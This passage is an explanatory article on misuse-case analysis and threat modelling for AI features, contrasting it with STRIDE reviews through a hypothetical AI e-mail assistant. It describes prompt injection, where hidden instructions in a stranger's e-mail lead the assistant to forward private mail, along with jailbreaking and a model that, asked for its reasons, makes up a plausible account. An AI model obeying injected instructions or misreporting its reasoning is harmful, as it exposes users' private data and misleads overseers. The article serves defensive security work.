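# Misuse-case analysis for AI features, and how it differs from conventional security review

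## Misuse cases, threat models and security reviews

Misuse-case analysis means listing the ways people could use a product to cause harm, so that its makers can prevent those uses, test for them or watch for them. It comes from software engineering, where researchers proposed it around 2000 as a way of working out what a planned system must not allow. Product teams can apply it to AI features, which are product functions whose output or actions come from a machine-learning model. In a conventional security review, which takes place before release, reviewers look for ways an attacker could break a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The two methods overlap, but a misuse case begins with something a person does with the product and ends in harm to someone, while a security review usually begins with the parts of the system and what could go wrong with each.

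### From use cases to misuse cases

The misuse case is a variation on the use case, a standard way to describe what software should do. A use case describes one complete interaction between a system and an actor, which is any person or thing outside the system that interacts with it. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) illustrates this with a cash machine. One customer's visit on one day, with her own PIN and a balance of $1,329.67, is a scenario. The use case is the general pattern of such visits, in which a customer inserts a card, has three tries at the PIN before the machine keeps the card, chooses a balance inquiry, reads the balance and takes the card back.

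Use cases work well for functions that customers want but badly for security. Customers seldom state security requirements directly. They worry about things that should not happen, and a list of wanted functions has no place for those worries. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl reasoned that unwanted behaviour is still behaviour, so analysts could describe it in the same form. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* defines a misuse case as the inverse of a use case, a function that the system should not allow. It is a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or a specific stakeholder, whereas a use case gives the user something of value. The person who starts a misuse case is a mis-actor, an actor whom the system's owners do not want it to support.

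A misuser need not be malicious. Røstad, in *An extended misuse case notation*, quotes a later definition by the two researchers in which a misuser may start a misuse case "either intentionally or inadvertently". Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, even treats icy weather as a hostile actor that "intends" to make a car skid, arguing that people reason well about opponents. Sindre and Opdahl (2008), in *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*, extend the method from security to availability, reliability and robustness.

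Sindre and Opdahl's standard example is an online shop. Their diagram shows ordinary use cases, such as browsing the catalogue, registering as a customer and ordering goods, as white ovals. It also shows, in inverted colours, a crook and her misuse cases: stealing card information, obtaining a password, tapping communication and flooding the system. An "includes" arrow from a misuse case to a use case means that the misuse relies on an ordinary function of the shop. "Prevents" and "detects" arrows run from a defensive function to the misuse it guards against. For instance, encrypting messages is meant to prevent misuse, and monitoring the system is meant to detect it.

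Flooding the system is the most instructive of the four because the crook needs only the shop's normal functions. For example, she could register as a new customer repeatedly until the shop has no capacity left for real ones, so one of the defences in the diagram blocks repeated registrations. Sindre and Opdahl tell analysts to look for "includes" arrows of this sort early, since many threats need little more than the system's normal functions.

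Røstad reports that Sindre and Opdahl later replaced both defensive arrows, including "prevents", with "mitigates", a weaker term they took from Alexander, because a countermeasure is unlikely to remove a threat entirely. In Alexander's example, a thief and a designer take turns, as in chess. The thief threatens to steal a car, so the designer adds a door lock. The thief's best reply is to break in and short the ignition, so the designer adds a lock on the transmission. After each defence, the designer considers the thief's next move and decides whether to stop based on cost.

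### What goes into a misuse case

The diagram gives only an overview. Most of the content is in a written template, which Sindre and Opdahl adapted from existing use-case templates. They fill it in for "Obtain password", in which the crook gets the shop operator's log-on. RIT's *Misuse Cases*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the same case step by step. The template's main fields are listed below.

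| Field | What it holds | Entry for "Obtain password" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic path | The usual steps, ending in success for the misuser | The crook breaks into a computer on the network, captures passing messages, picks out likely usernames and passwords, and logs on with them |
| Capture points | Places on the path where a defence could stop or detect the misuse | The password has changed or expired; the shop accepts operator log-ons only from a particular address |
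| Assumptions | Conditions that the misuse depends on and that the system cannot guarantee | The operator logs on over the network |
| Worst-case threat | The outcome if the misuse succeeds | The crook keeps the operator's powers indefinitely and nobody catches her |
| Misuser profile | What the analyst can say about skill, access and intent | Highly skilled, perhaps a computer administrator with criminal intent |
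| Stakeholders and threats | Who loses, and what | The shop loses turnover or its customers' confidence; customers lose privacy or money |

The assumptions field lists conditions the attack depends on, and each one suggests a way to stop it. If the operator never logs on over the network, for example, this path fails however skilled the crook is. Preconditions, which the template lists separately, work the same way but lie within the system's control. One precondition here is that the shop allows the operator to log on over the network. Another field links the case to business rules. In this example, one rule gives the operator full privileges on the shop's system, the computer it runs on and the other computers in the local network. An analyst who sees that rule next to the worst-case threat may well conclude that the rule is too generous.

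Sindre and Opdahl want analysts to note known or suggested defences in the capture points, but not to choose between them. Their rough guideline is that the customer's wish for something not to happen is a requirement, whereas the means of preventing it is design. For example, "The crook never gets operator authorities" is a requirement, while password expiry and restricted addresses are candidate designs. Choosing between these designs requires a closer analysis of risk and cost than a misuse case contains.

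Keeping the two apart has practical benefits. A team that writes "encrypt all messages" straight into its requirements has made a design decision before comparing it with the alternatives, some of which may be physical or organisational. It also fails to record the reason for the decision. Sindre and Opdahl imagine a shop that judges an attack unlikely and chooses a cheap, weak defence. After release, somebody publishes instructions for the attack. If the team recorded the misuse case, it can raise its estimate of the risk, find the parts of the design that depended on the old estimate, and look up the stronger defences it passed over.

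The record can also change what a team builds. Suppose a function is useful but not essential, and cheap to write, but allows a dangerous misuse that only an expensive defence can stop. The true cost of the function includes that defence, so it may be sensible to drop the function. This is why Sindre and Opdahl begin with the ordinary use cases, since misuse depends on there being a function to misuse. They also suggest repeating the analysis once the team has provisionally chosen its defences, because attackers will look for other openings. When they published the template, they had tried it only on small examples. Later experiments tested how well such methods work.

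### Abuse cases

McDermott and Fox published a similar concept, the abuse case, a year before the first misuse-case paper. They define it as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or a stakeholder. Because the definition requires harm, an interaction that reveals a secret encryption key to the wrong person is not an abuse case until that person does something with the key, such as posting it on a public website.

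McDermott and Fox keep abuse cases in a separate diagram, so no arrows connect use and misuse, but they describe the attacker more fully, by resources, skills and objectives. In their example, a teaching laboratory that students reach over the internet, the "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and gives up after about 24 hours. The "Nazgul" has an organisation's budget, superior technical skills and up to 90 days. Whether a defence is adequate depends on the attacker, and McDermott and Fox accept that a short, 40-bit encryption key may be enough against the Script Kiddie but not against the Nazgul. Abuse cases and misuse cases are similar enough that "misuse case" can refer to both.

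### What a conventional security review does

A security review has its own vocabulary. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can read data, integrity that only the right people can change it and only in appropriate ways, and availability that the system is ready when people need it. To find out where these properties could fail, reviewers commonly use threat modelling. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the work to four questions:

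1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The wording is deliberately loose, so that both an executive and an engineer can answer. The third question leaves room for more than a technical fix, since a team can also remove the risky function, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which is not worth doing because the company would have to protect data it never uses again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners, includes a version in *What is threat modeling?* that ends with "Did we do a good enough job?", which suits a team that is just starting.

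To answer the first question, reviewers often draw a data-flow diagram. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues use the example of an invented company, Fabrikam, whose server collects accounting files from salespeople's laptops and produces weekly sales reports. The diagram has symbols for processes (the program that collects the files), data stores (the sales database), data flows (the transfer from laptop to server) and "interactors", the people and outside systems at the edges. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. At Fabrikam it runs between the laptops and the server, because an attacker could control a laptop and send any data from it. The diagram has to be complete to be useful. Fabrikam's first draft showed data going into the database but nobody reading it, which meant that the reviewers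 had left out the readers and every threat connected with them.

Checklists help with the second question. The best known is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. Each letter stands for a type of threat that violates a property a secure system should have. The examples below adapt the Fabrikam case.

| Threat | Property at stake | Example |
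|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A rival's server poses as Fabrikam's and receives the sales files |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a file on its way over the internet |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites old figures and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker makes the server unreachable on the last day of the quarter |
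| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An attacker gets the collection program to run the attacker's own code |

Reviewers then go through the diagram element by element, checking a process against all six threat types, a data flow or data store against tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and an interactor against spoofing and repudiation. This replaces a vague worry with a finite list of small questions. The method does find problems. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), a consultant's account of about nine months of work with customers, reports insecure design in every engagement. But it does not prove a system secure, because, as Hernan and colleagues concede, parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Combining them often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

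Kohnfelder and Garg, who invented STRIDE, also recognized its limits. They define a threat by its undesirable effect on system resources, such as files or data in transit. At the end of their paper, they list problems that software alone cannot fully address, including administrators who misuse their legitimate powers and products from a trusted company that send a user's profile back to the company without asking. They recommend that every review record whether the product addresses these problems.

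An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. In the example from *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), the goal at the top is to open a safe, and below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Some branches require several steps together. To overhear the combination, for instance, a thief must listen to the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. The analyst estimates a cost for each lowest branch, then works out the cost of each branch above it, taking the cheapest where there are alternatives and the sum where a thief needs every step.

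The tree can then show how much a defence raises the cost of an attack. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person more might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but threatening them would then be cheaper, at $60,000, so the defence adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

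### Red-teaming, general-purpose models and prompt injection

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as misusers or ordinary users to find harmful behaviour. McDermott and Fox proposed something similar when they advised forming a test team with the same skills and resources as the attacker in an abuse case, and having it attack the system.

A general-purpose model is one trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

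Prompt injection occurs when a model follows an instruction in content it was only meant to process. For example, a mail assistant summarising an e-mail might follow an instruction in it to forward the rest of the inbox. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes this as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside other content, and distinguishes it from direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker addresses the model directly.

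## What a conventional security review misses in an AI feature

Suppose a company adds an assistant that runs on a general-purpose language model to its e-mail service. The assistant reads a user's inbox, summarises messages, drafts replies and can send them. The service has 2 million users who each make 10 requests a day, for a total of 20 million.

Before release, the company's security reviewers draw a data-flow diagram. It shows the user, the mail store, the assistant, and the outside mail system that carries messages between the user and other people. They mark trust boundaries where the user logs in and where outside mail comes in, then check each element against the six STRIDE threat types. The table below lists five ways the assistant could contribute to harm and whether this review would find each one.

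| Case | Would a STRIDE review find it? |
|---|---|
| A thief logs in with a stolen password and reads the user's mail | Yes, as spoofing and information disclosure |
| A stranger's e-mail contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards private messages | Only if the reviewers treat the content of mail as possible instructions |
| A subscriber has the assistant write fraudulent e-mails tailored to each victim | No, because the subscriber breaks no control |
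| A user's partner, who knows the password, tracks the user through their mail | Not reliably, because the login works as designed |
| The assistant summarises a message wrongly, and the user trusts the summary | No, because there is no attacker |

Conventional security reviews are meant for problems like a stolen email password. Reviewers ask how someone could pose as the user, and recommend known defences such as a second login step or a warning when somebody logs in from a new device. An AI email assistant makes the theft somewhat worse, because the thief can ask it for every message about money instead of searching for them. Otherwise the threat and the defences are the same as for any mail service.

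### Harm by people who are allowed in

The fraudulent subscriber has paid for the account, logs in under their own name, reads only their own mail and sends messages from their own address, so nothing on the diagram goes wrong. The reviewers are checking whether someone could deceive the mail service. A message posing as a bank's could also be called spoofing, but it deceives the recipient, who may never have used the service and appears on the diagram only as part of the outside mail system.

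NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines mainly for developers of large general-purpose models, has separate terms for what the thief and the subscriber do. Unauthorised access generally means getting into a system without permission. Unauthorised use means misusing access that the developer has granted, for example by violating the terms of service or "jailbreaking" the model (getting round its safeguards). Only one of the draft's seven objectives is about preventing unauthorised access, and most of a conventional security review would fall under it. The other six cover identifying, measuring, reducing, monitoring and reporting misuse more generally. NIST wrote the guidelines for serious threats to public safety, so they might not cover an ordinary fraud, but the distinction applies equally to a mail assistant.

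The same product can also fall into two categories that security teams usually treat separately. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes AI for offence, such as writing a phishing campaign, from AI for business value, such as a customer chatbot. The company built its mail assistant for business value, but the fraudster uses it for offence. Reviewers who consider only the assistant's business purpose will look for attacks on it and overlook attacks made with it.

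The partner is harder to classify. A reviewer could list the partner under spoofing, next to the thief, because the partner uses someone else's account, but the defences against the thief do little to stop the partner. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) explains that a partner may know the password because the couple shared it, can answer the security questions, and can read a one-time login code from the locked screen of a phone in the same room. In one incident the paper cites, a woman unlocked her husband's phone by placing his finger on the fingerprint reader while he slept.

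None of this takes technical skill. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026), a study of connected healthcare devices, uses the term "UI-bound adversaries" for abusers who work through a device's ordinary user interface, and suggests that mainstream threat models may leave them out partly because their methods are simple. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security, which together anticipated 29 kinds of attacker and 100 types of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. Some researchers now include them, as in *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025), where the threat model assumes that the adversary can already unlock the phone.

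Reviewers may also misjudge what needs protecting, and how well, when the attacker is the user's partner. The partner may care little about card numbers but a great deal about calendars, locations and who has been writing to whom. The partner also may not weigh costs against gains, as attack trees assume a burglar does. Schneier, who popularised attack trees, recalls working out the combination of a padlock at home as a child. Its 10,000 possible combinations might have kept out a burglar, but he had unlimited access and a free day.

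People tracked their partners through e-mail long before mail assistants existed, and Levy and Schneier note that insider attacks share some features with this kind of tracking. The assistant reduces the effort it takes. A partner who once had to read hundreds of messages could ask for a list of where the user went last month and whom they met, drawn from tickets, receipts and invitations.

The fraud and the hidden instructions also harm people who are not users. The recipients of the fraudulent e-mails lose money, and people who wrote to the user in confidence have their messages forwarded to a stranger. Threat modelling can take such people into account. The *Threat Modeling Guide* from W3C, the web standards body, is meant for people who write technical specifications in general. It adds the question of who may use or be affected by the thing under review, and asks what harms may result.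 If a review omits people other than users, that is because of how the reviewers set its scope, which they could widen for any kind of software.

### Instructions hidden in mail

STRIDE seems better suited to the hidden instructions, since there is an attacker who steals data, but whether reviewers find the threat depends on what they assume about the mail. The stranger's message arrives unaltered, so nobody has tampered with it. An ordinary mail program just displays the text of a message, and short of a bug, no wording could make it forward the rest of the inbox. Reviewers who assume the same of the assistant will see nothing wrong. If they instead treat every message as possible instructions, they will draw a trust boundary between the mail and the model and recognise the case as an elevation of privilege, because a stranger who could only deliver a message can now use the assistant's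 power to read and forward everything.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three published threat-modelling methods, all adapted to AI, on a similar system. A small company used it to read customers' e-mails and attachments with a language model and write market reports for them. The researchers compared the results with a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation. The STRIDE-based method did not identify prompt injection, although its creators had added several attacks specific to machine learning. The other two methods flagged it in all four processes examined. One of the company's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

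This evidence is limited because it comes from one system and a survey of seven developers who had read a report on the methods but hadn't applied them. The researchers also matched each method's findings to OWASP's list themselves and left out doubtful matches. The STRIDE-based method did include "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates outside input to change how a model behaves, and a more generous reader might have counted that as prompt injection. Still, a developer could work through such a method without encountering prompt injection, which OWASP ranks as the top risk.

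Prompt injection is easier to find than to remove. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, a well-understood flaw. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a command into a field meant for something else, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the program's command separately from whatever the user typed, so the database can never interpret the typed text as a command. SQL injection was common for years and is now rare.

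A language model does not enforce a barrier between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's e-mail all reach it as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, train the model to give them less weight, or try to detect attacks. These measures help, but they do not create an enforced barrier, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) adds that no fixed rule can block every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

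Security engineers know part of this problem as the "confused deputy", a component with special powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be corrected, but David C describes a language model as "inherently confusable". *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper for the security company NCC Group, proposes treating the model itself as a potential attacker and denying it access to anything an attacker should not have. Reviewers can then apply STRIDE to the mail assistant's diagram in the usual way, but an assistant that cannot read private mail or send messages has lost most of its purpose. The company has to decide how much risk to accept, and David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

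### Wrong answers and varying ones

Suppose a landlord emails a tenant to say they must reply by 13 May to renew the lease. An AI assistant's summary of the email gives the date as 30 May, and the tenant, who reads only the summary, loses the flat. This error fits none of the STRIDE threat categories. Nobody posed as anyone else or altered the message, which is still in the inbox with the right date, and the service was available throughout.

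Microsoft calls this accidental misuse in its February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, and describes three common patterns. Users may overestimate the system and treat its output as expert judgement. They may apply the output outside its intended setting or assume safeguards that do not exist. Or they may accept wrong or incomplete answers, typically because the design makes errors hard to spot. The tenant's mistake is the third kind, and it is difficult to prevent through design because a summary saves time only if the user does not read the original.

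Methods adapted to AI can miss this too. In a test by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, none of the three methods identified misinformation or excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than is safe) as a threat. The developers rated all three methods lowest for finding threats that involve people as well as technology. NIST's guidelines leave out accidental harm. Misuse cases can include it, but an analyst who looks only for malicious users will miss it.

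Microsoft also stresses that a model can give different answers to the same input. It lists this "nondeterminism" first among three characteristics that change threat modelling, along with models' tendency to follow instructions and their growing access to tools and memory. Some of the variation is deliberate, because developers usually let a model choose among likely words partly at random. Server load also varies, and this is the main reason identical requests get different answers, according to research by Thinking Machines Lab that the software developer Willison (2025) summarises. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size slightly affects the calculations.

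Engineers can remove this variation in output if they accept slower responses. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable results but runs about 34% slower on average, compared with the 61.5% slowdown Thinking Machines Lab had reported.

Repeatable answers would help engineers reproduce a fault, but they would not make the assistant predictable. Most of its 20 million daily requests concern different messages, and a small change in wording can change the result. A fault that occurs once in a million requests would still occur about 20 times a day, and it would be hard to find beforehand. Even if the assistant got a date wrong in one summary out of 1,000, a team that checked 100 summaries would have about a 90% chance of seeing no error. Conventional software has rare faults too, but engineers can often trace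 one to a particular line of code and correct it, whereas the tenant's wrong date has no such line behind it.

### Microsoft's comparison

Microsoft's guidance includes a table that compares traditional systems with AI systems in eight respects, and much of what it lists for AI is sound. A model is a new target for attackers, who may try to steal it, corrupt its training data or extract information from it. It can also produce biased or offensive content. Its workings are hard to inspect, so logs might record that the mail assistant forwarded a message but not why. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because it will make up a plausible answer instead of accurately analysing what it did, as Shostack (2026) warns in *PHANTOM-B*.

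Microsoft's account of traditional systems is less reliable. It limits the risk from their outputs to "system downtime, unauthorized access, or data corruption", and their safety concerns generally to failures and outages. But an ordinary mail program can help someone stalk a partner while working perfectly. Microsoft presents data quality as an additional concern for AI, but wrong figures in Fabrikam's database would have produced wrong sales reports as well. It also contrasts the fixed rules of traditional software with AI that evolves because it "learns from data". But a company can keep the model in its mail assistant unchanged between releases, and the outputs will still vary for the reasons above.

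Microsoft overstates the difference when it adds, below the table, that "traditional threat modeling assumes that risks can be 100% mitigated". OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* lists four common ways to deal with a threat: mitigate, eliminate, transfer or accept it. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* and Shostack, in his four questions, also treat accepting or transferring a risk as an ordinary alternative to fixing it.

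The claim does, however, reflect a real difference. When a conventional team accepts a risk, a complete fix is often available, but the team decides it is not worth making. For example, a team that leaves its website open to SQL injection could close the hole with parameterised queries. The mail assistant's team has no equivalent fix for prompt injection. Microsoft's practical conclusion that designers should limit the damage a misled model can do follows from this difference, regardless of what earlier threat modellers assumed.

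A shorter Microsoft page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, is more careful. It describes the work as extending traditional security practice and tells teams to list user trust and the correctness of responses among the things they protect. Listing correctness would give reviewers a reason to ask about the tenant's summary.

### Whether AI needs new methods

Security specialists disagree about how much of this calls for new methods. Tsafac Nkombong (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, argues that traditional methods target deterministic systems and fail to address AI, and proposes a six-phase framework that still adapts STRIDE instead of discarding it. In a first trial on one chatbot, the new framework cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE's six, for attacks on AI agents (models that can take actions with tools). *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a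 review of threats to systems built on language models, keeps the original six and reinterprets them.

Which of these a team picks makes little difference for the mail assistant. A category for attacks on agents would remind reviewers to look for hidden instructions, but the subscriber and the partner do not attack the assistant, and the tenant's case involves no attack.

Shostack's consultancy takes a more conservative view. In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack takes a position between those who see nothing new in AI security and those who want entirely new frameworks. Organisations have long had to protect data pipelines and analytical models, and Novack argues that AI has increased the scale of the work but "the underlying principles are not new". In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy reports that engineers who spend an afternoon on a catalogue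 of AI threats keep finding things they already knew from STRIDE. The consultancy sells threat-modelling training, so it has an interest in the method's survival, but there are good reasons to take its argument seriously.

If security reviewers overlook a fraudulent subscriber, the cause is their choice of method and has little to do with AI. Analysts have been able to describe such a user with misuse cases for about 25 years. In Sindre and Opdahl's example, a crook floods an online shop using only its normal functions.

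AI products are still software. If the code that fetches mail for the assistant fails to check whose mailbox it is opening, one user will receive summaries of another's email, even if the model works correctly. A conventional review is the right way to find that flaw. Shostack lists "missing security engineering" as one of the eight threats in PHANTOM-B, a checklist for the parts of a system that use a language model, and argues that adding a model magnifies existing ordinary weaknesses. Rushing to release an AI feature makes this problem worse.

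Some apparent AI failures are also failures to put ordinary controls around the AI. Shostack imagines a language model that approves expense claims, and an employee who claims for a stay at the Ritz and attaches a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve such claims than to argue. With no other controls, the company pays. A spending limit in ordinary code would stop the payment even if the model approved the claim.

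But Dandy accepts that nobody can threat-model a language model in the same way as a database. Shostack regards prompt injection as currently unsolvable and the problems of language models as seemingly inherent, with defences that work only some of the time. PHANTOM-B exists because of these problems, and its other seven threats are prompt injection, hallucination (output at odds with the facts), treating the model as human, answers that nobody can explain, faults in the training data, over-reliance and bias. Shostack recommends using it on the language-model parts of a system and STRIDE on the whole system.

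Together, the two lists would cover the mail assistant better than either alone. STRIDE deals with the stolen password, and PHANTOM-B prompts reviewers to consider the hidden instructions and the wrong summary. Neither points clearly to the fraudulent subscriber or the partner, though a reviewer might think of them under "missing security engineering". To find those two, someone has to start by asking what the people who use the product might want to do with it.

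### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of the differences are matters of degree. Authorised users could always do harm with ordinary functions, but a mail program without an assistant has few functions to abuse, whereas a general-purpose model can write almost anything a fraudster asks for. Harm to outsiders and over-reliance on a computer's output are also older than AI, as are intermittent faults. The model makes such faults more common and harder to predict, so a team must test more, but it does not need a new theory of security.

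A language model does not firmly separate instructions from data, so its input can act as a command. In conventional software this is a defect with a known fix, but in a language model it follows from how the system works. Wrong summaries also follow from how the model works, so a team can make them rarer but cannot fix them the way it would fix a faulty line of code.

The new problems are therefore mostly not the ones that reviewers miss. Reviewers who understand how a language model handles text can find prompt injection with their existing tools, but they cannot eliminate it. The subscriber and partner cases involve nothing fundamentally new, yet a review organised around the system's components can easily miss both.

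## How to list the misuse cases of an AI feature

A team can list misuse cases more reliably by following a fixed series of steps than by asking a few colleagues what might go wrong, which depends heavily on who is free that day. The team describes the feature as it really runs, decides whom and what to protect, looks for misuse from several starting points, compares its list with published catalogues, and writes out each case in full. Tools that generate lists can speed this up, but they need the same description of the feature.

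### Describing the feature as it runs

Design documents often describe a feature as its designers first planned it. The team needs to describe the version that users will get, because many misuse cases depend on details that change late. The table below does this for the mail assistant.

| Question | The mail assistant |
|---|---|
| How does the software assemble the prompt? | It joins the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of any messages that seem relevant |
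| What outside content can enter? | Anything a stranger can send, including attachments and calendar invitations |
| What can the model remember? | Nothing by itself, but the software keeps a history of requests and a file of notes about the user, and adds the notes to later prompts |
| Which tools can the model call? | Search the mailbox, draft, send and forward |
| Where must a person approve? | Before each message goes out, unless the user has switched on automatic sending |

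Suppose the original design required the user to approve every message, and engineers added an option to send automatically after early users complained. A team working from the original design would miss that, for anyone who has turned this option on, hidden instructions could send private mail out of the account without the user seeing it. Approval also doesn't protect against the fraudulent subscriber or the partner, because they approve the messages themselves.

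Memory also creates misuse cases. A hidden instruction that gets into the file of notes could affect later requests even after the user deletes the message it came from. A partner who read the history of requests would see what the user has been asking about, which might include how to leave the relationship.

Published descriptions of language-model systems can help a team notice what it has left out. *LLM in the Middle* lists seven design choices that affect security, including where prompts come from, which resources the model can reach and whether it keeps learning while in use. The paper is about attacks on these systems, so a team also has to describe the users and what they want.

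### Deciding whom and what to protect

*Threat Modeling for Intimate Partner Abuse*, a set of training slides by Galperin, begins with two questions: what do you want to protect, and who do you want to protect it from? A security reviewer might answer that the mail store needs protection from intruders. For misuse cases, the answer should start with people, including those who never use the product. The mail assistant could harm its user, people who write to the user in confidence, people who receive mail it drafted, and people mentioned in the messages. They could lose money, privacy, a home or their physical safety.

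The team then writes down what the feature must never do. For the mail assistant, the statements might be:

- It never sends or forwards mail because of an instruction in somebody else's message.
- Nobody uses it to obtain money by deception.
- Nobody uses it to follow another person's movements or contacts without their free consent.
- Nobody misses a deadline because a summary gave the wrong date.

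These are requirements in Sindre and Opdahl's sense, so they leave open how the company will meet them. The company can't guarantee that it will always meet them, because no known measure fully prevents prompt injection and some summaries will be wrong. But the requirements give the team something definite to test against and make it obvious when a proposed release falls short.

### Four starting points

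A team can look for misuse by starting from the people who might misuse the feature, the model's capabilities, the possible harms, or the system diagram. With each approach, the team will find some cases easily and tend to overlook others.

| Starting point | Question | Finds easily | Tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who might misuse this, and what do they want? | The subscriber, the partner, the thief | Harm that nobody intends |
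| Capability | What can the model do, and who would want that? | Fraud, impersonation, searching through someone's mail | Harm from what the model does badly |
| Harm | What could people lose, and how might it happen? | The tenant's lost flat | Technical routes to the harm |
| Diagram | What could go wrong at each part and boundary? | Hidden instructions, one user receiving another's mail | People who use the product as designed |

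Starting from the actor works best when the team describes people by their access and aims as well as their skill. A user's partner and a thief may both have the password to an account but want different things from it. The team should also include people with some authority over the user, such as an employer who administers the account, and an ordinary user in a hurry, because a list of malicious actors would miss misuse that involves no malice.

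When the team starts from capability, it lists what the assistant can do, regardless of the product's purpose. The assistant can write fluently in many languages, search years of mail in seconds and imitate the user's style from old messages. Imitating the user's style is useful for drafting replies, and equally useful to anyone with access to the account who wants to impersonate the user. It is hard to know when to stop, because there is no complete list of a general-purpose model's capabilities. NIST lists this problem first among the challenges of managing misuse.

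Starting from harm means working backwards from a loss to the actions that could cause it. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) argues that existing threat-modelling tools focus on technical systems and are less suited to interpersonal threats. It proposes a framework, HARMS, for finding harms that involve people and need no technical attack. Starting from harm can produce entries that are too vague to use, such as "loss of trust". A harm becomes a misuse case only when the team can describe the sequence of actions that leads to it and name who suffers.

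A team can extend its existing STRIDE review to produce the diagram. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. Its diagram shows the web application, the health records, the language model, outside tools, and the orchestrator (the software that decides which tool to call next). The diagram also marks eight security boundaries, and the paper treats everything that crosses one as a possible attack. Its list of threats combines a STRIDE analysis with entries from two catalogues, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS.

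They also join the threats into paths, each ending in one of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records or making the service unavailable. Each path separates what must already have gone wrong from the attack itself. To leak records, for example, an attacker first has to gain control of what enters the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject an instruction. The paths show where several attacks depend on the same step, so that one defence could block them all. But each path describes an attack on the system, so the tree would leave out a clinician who trusts a wrong summary, or one who uses authorised access to look up a neighbour's records.

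A team with little time should probably start with actors and harms, since its security reviewers will already have covered most of what it would find from the diagram. Several starting points will lead to the subscriber's fraud. The team needs to write it up only once, but should note any defences each starting point suggests.

### Surveying similar models and writing threat profiles

NIST's draft guidelines on misuse describe a procedure that starts with a model's capabilities and ends with written misuse cases. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second version, from January 2025, took account of comments from more than 70 experts, and a further round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists their status since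 then as "processing consultation", with no final version listed.

In the first of the procedure's two parts, NIST asks developers to forecast what a planned model will be able to do from "proxy models", similar models that people already use. Developers should prefer proxies that are widely deployed and well studied, and collect three kinds of evidence about them: how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards work. Less similar models can also help. If a weaker model already presents a risk, developers should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one. NIST also wants developers to record the forecast's uncertainty, and suggests letting experts experiment with unfinished versions of the model.

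A product team usually has an easier task, because the model it plans to use already exists. The mail assistant's team could study reports of misuse of that model and of other companies' mail assistants. Some developers publish such evidence, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It examined the activity of accounts it had caught misusing Claude in a period ending in March 2026, and mapped that activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods used in ordinary cyber-attacks. It recorded 13,873 actions, which used 482 techniques and covered all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from early reconnaissance to final damage.

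Evidence of this kind shows that people misuse models at every stage of an attack, so a team that considers only writing malicious code will miss many misuse cases. However, the evidence covers only the accounts that the company's safeguards and investigators found, so it is unlikely to include someone who quietly reads a partner's mail.

The second part of NIST's procedure is to write threat profiles. Each one identifies:

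1. the actor or actors who might misuse the model;
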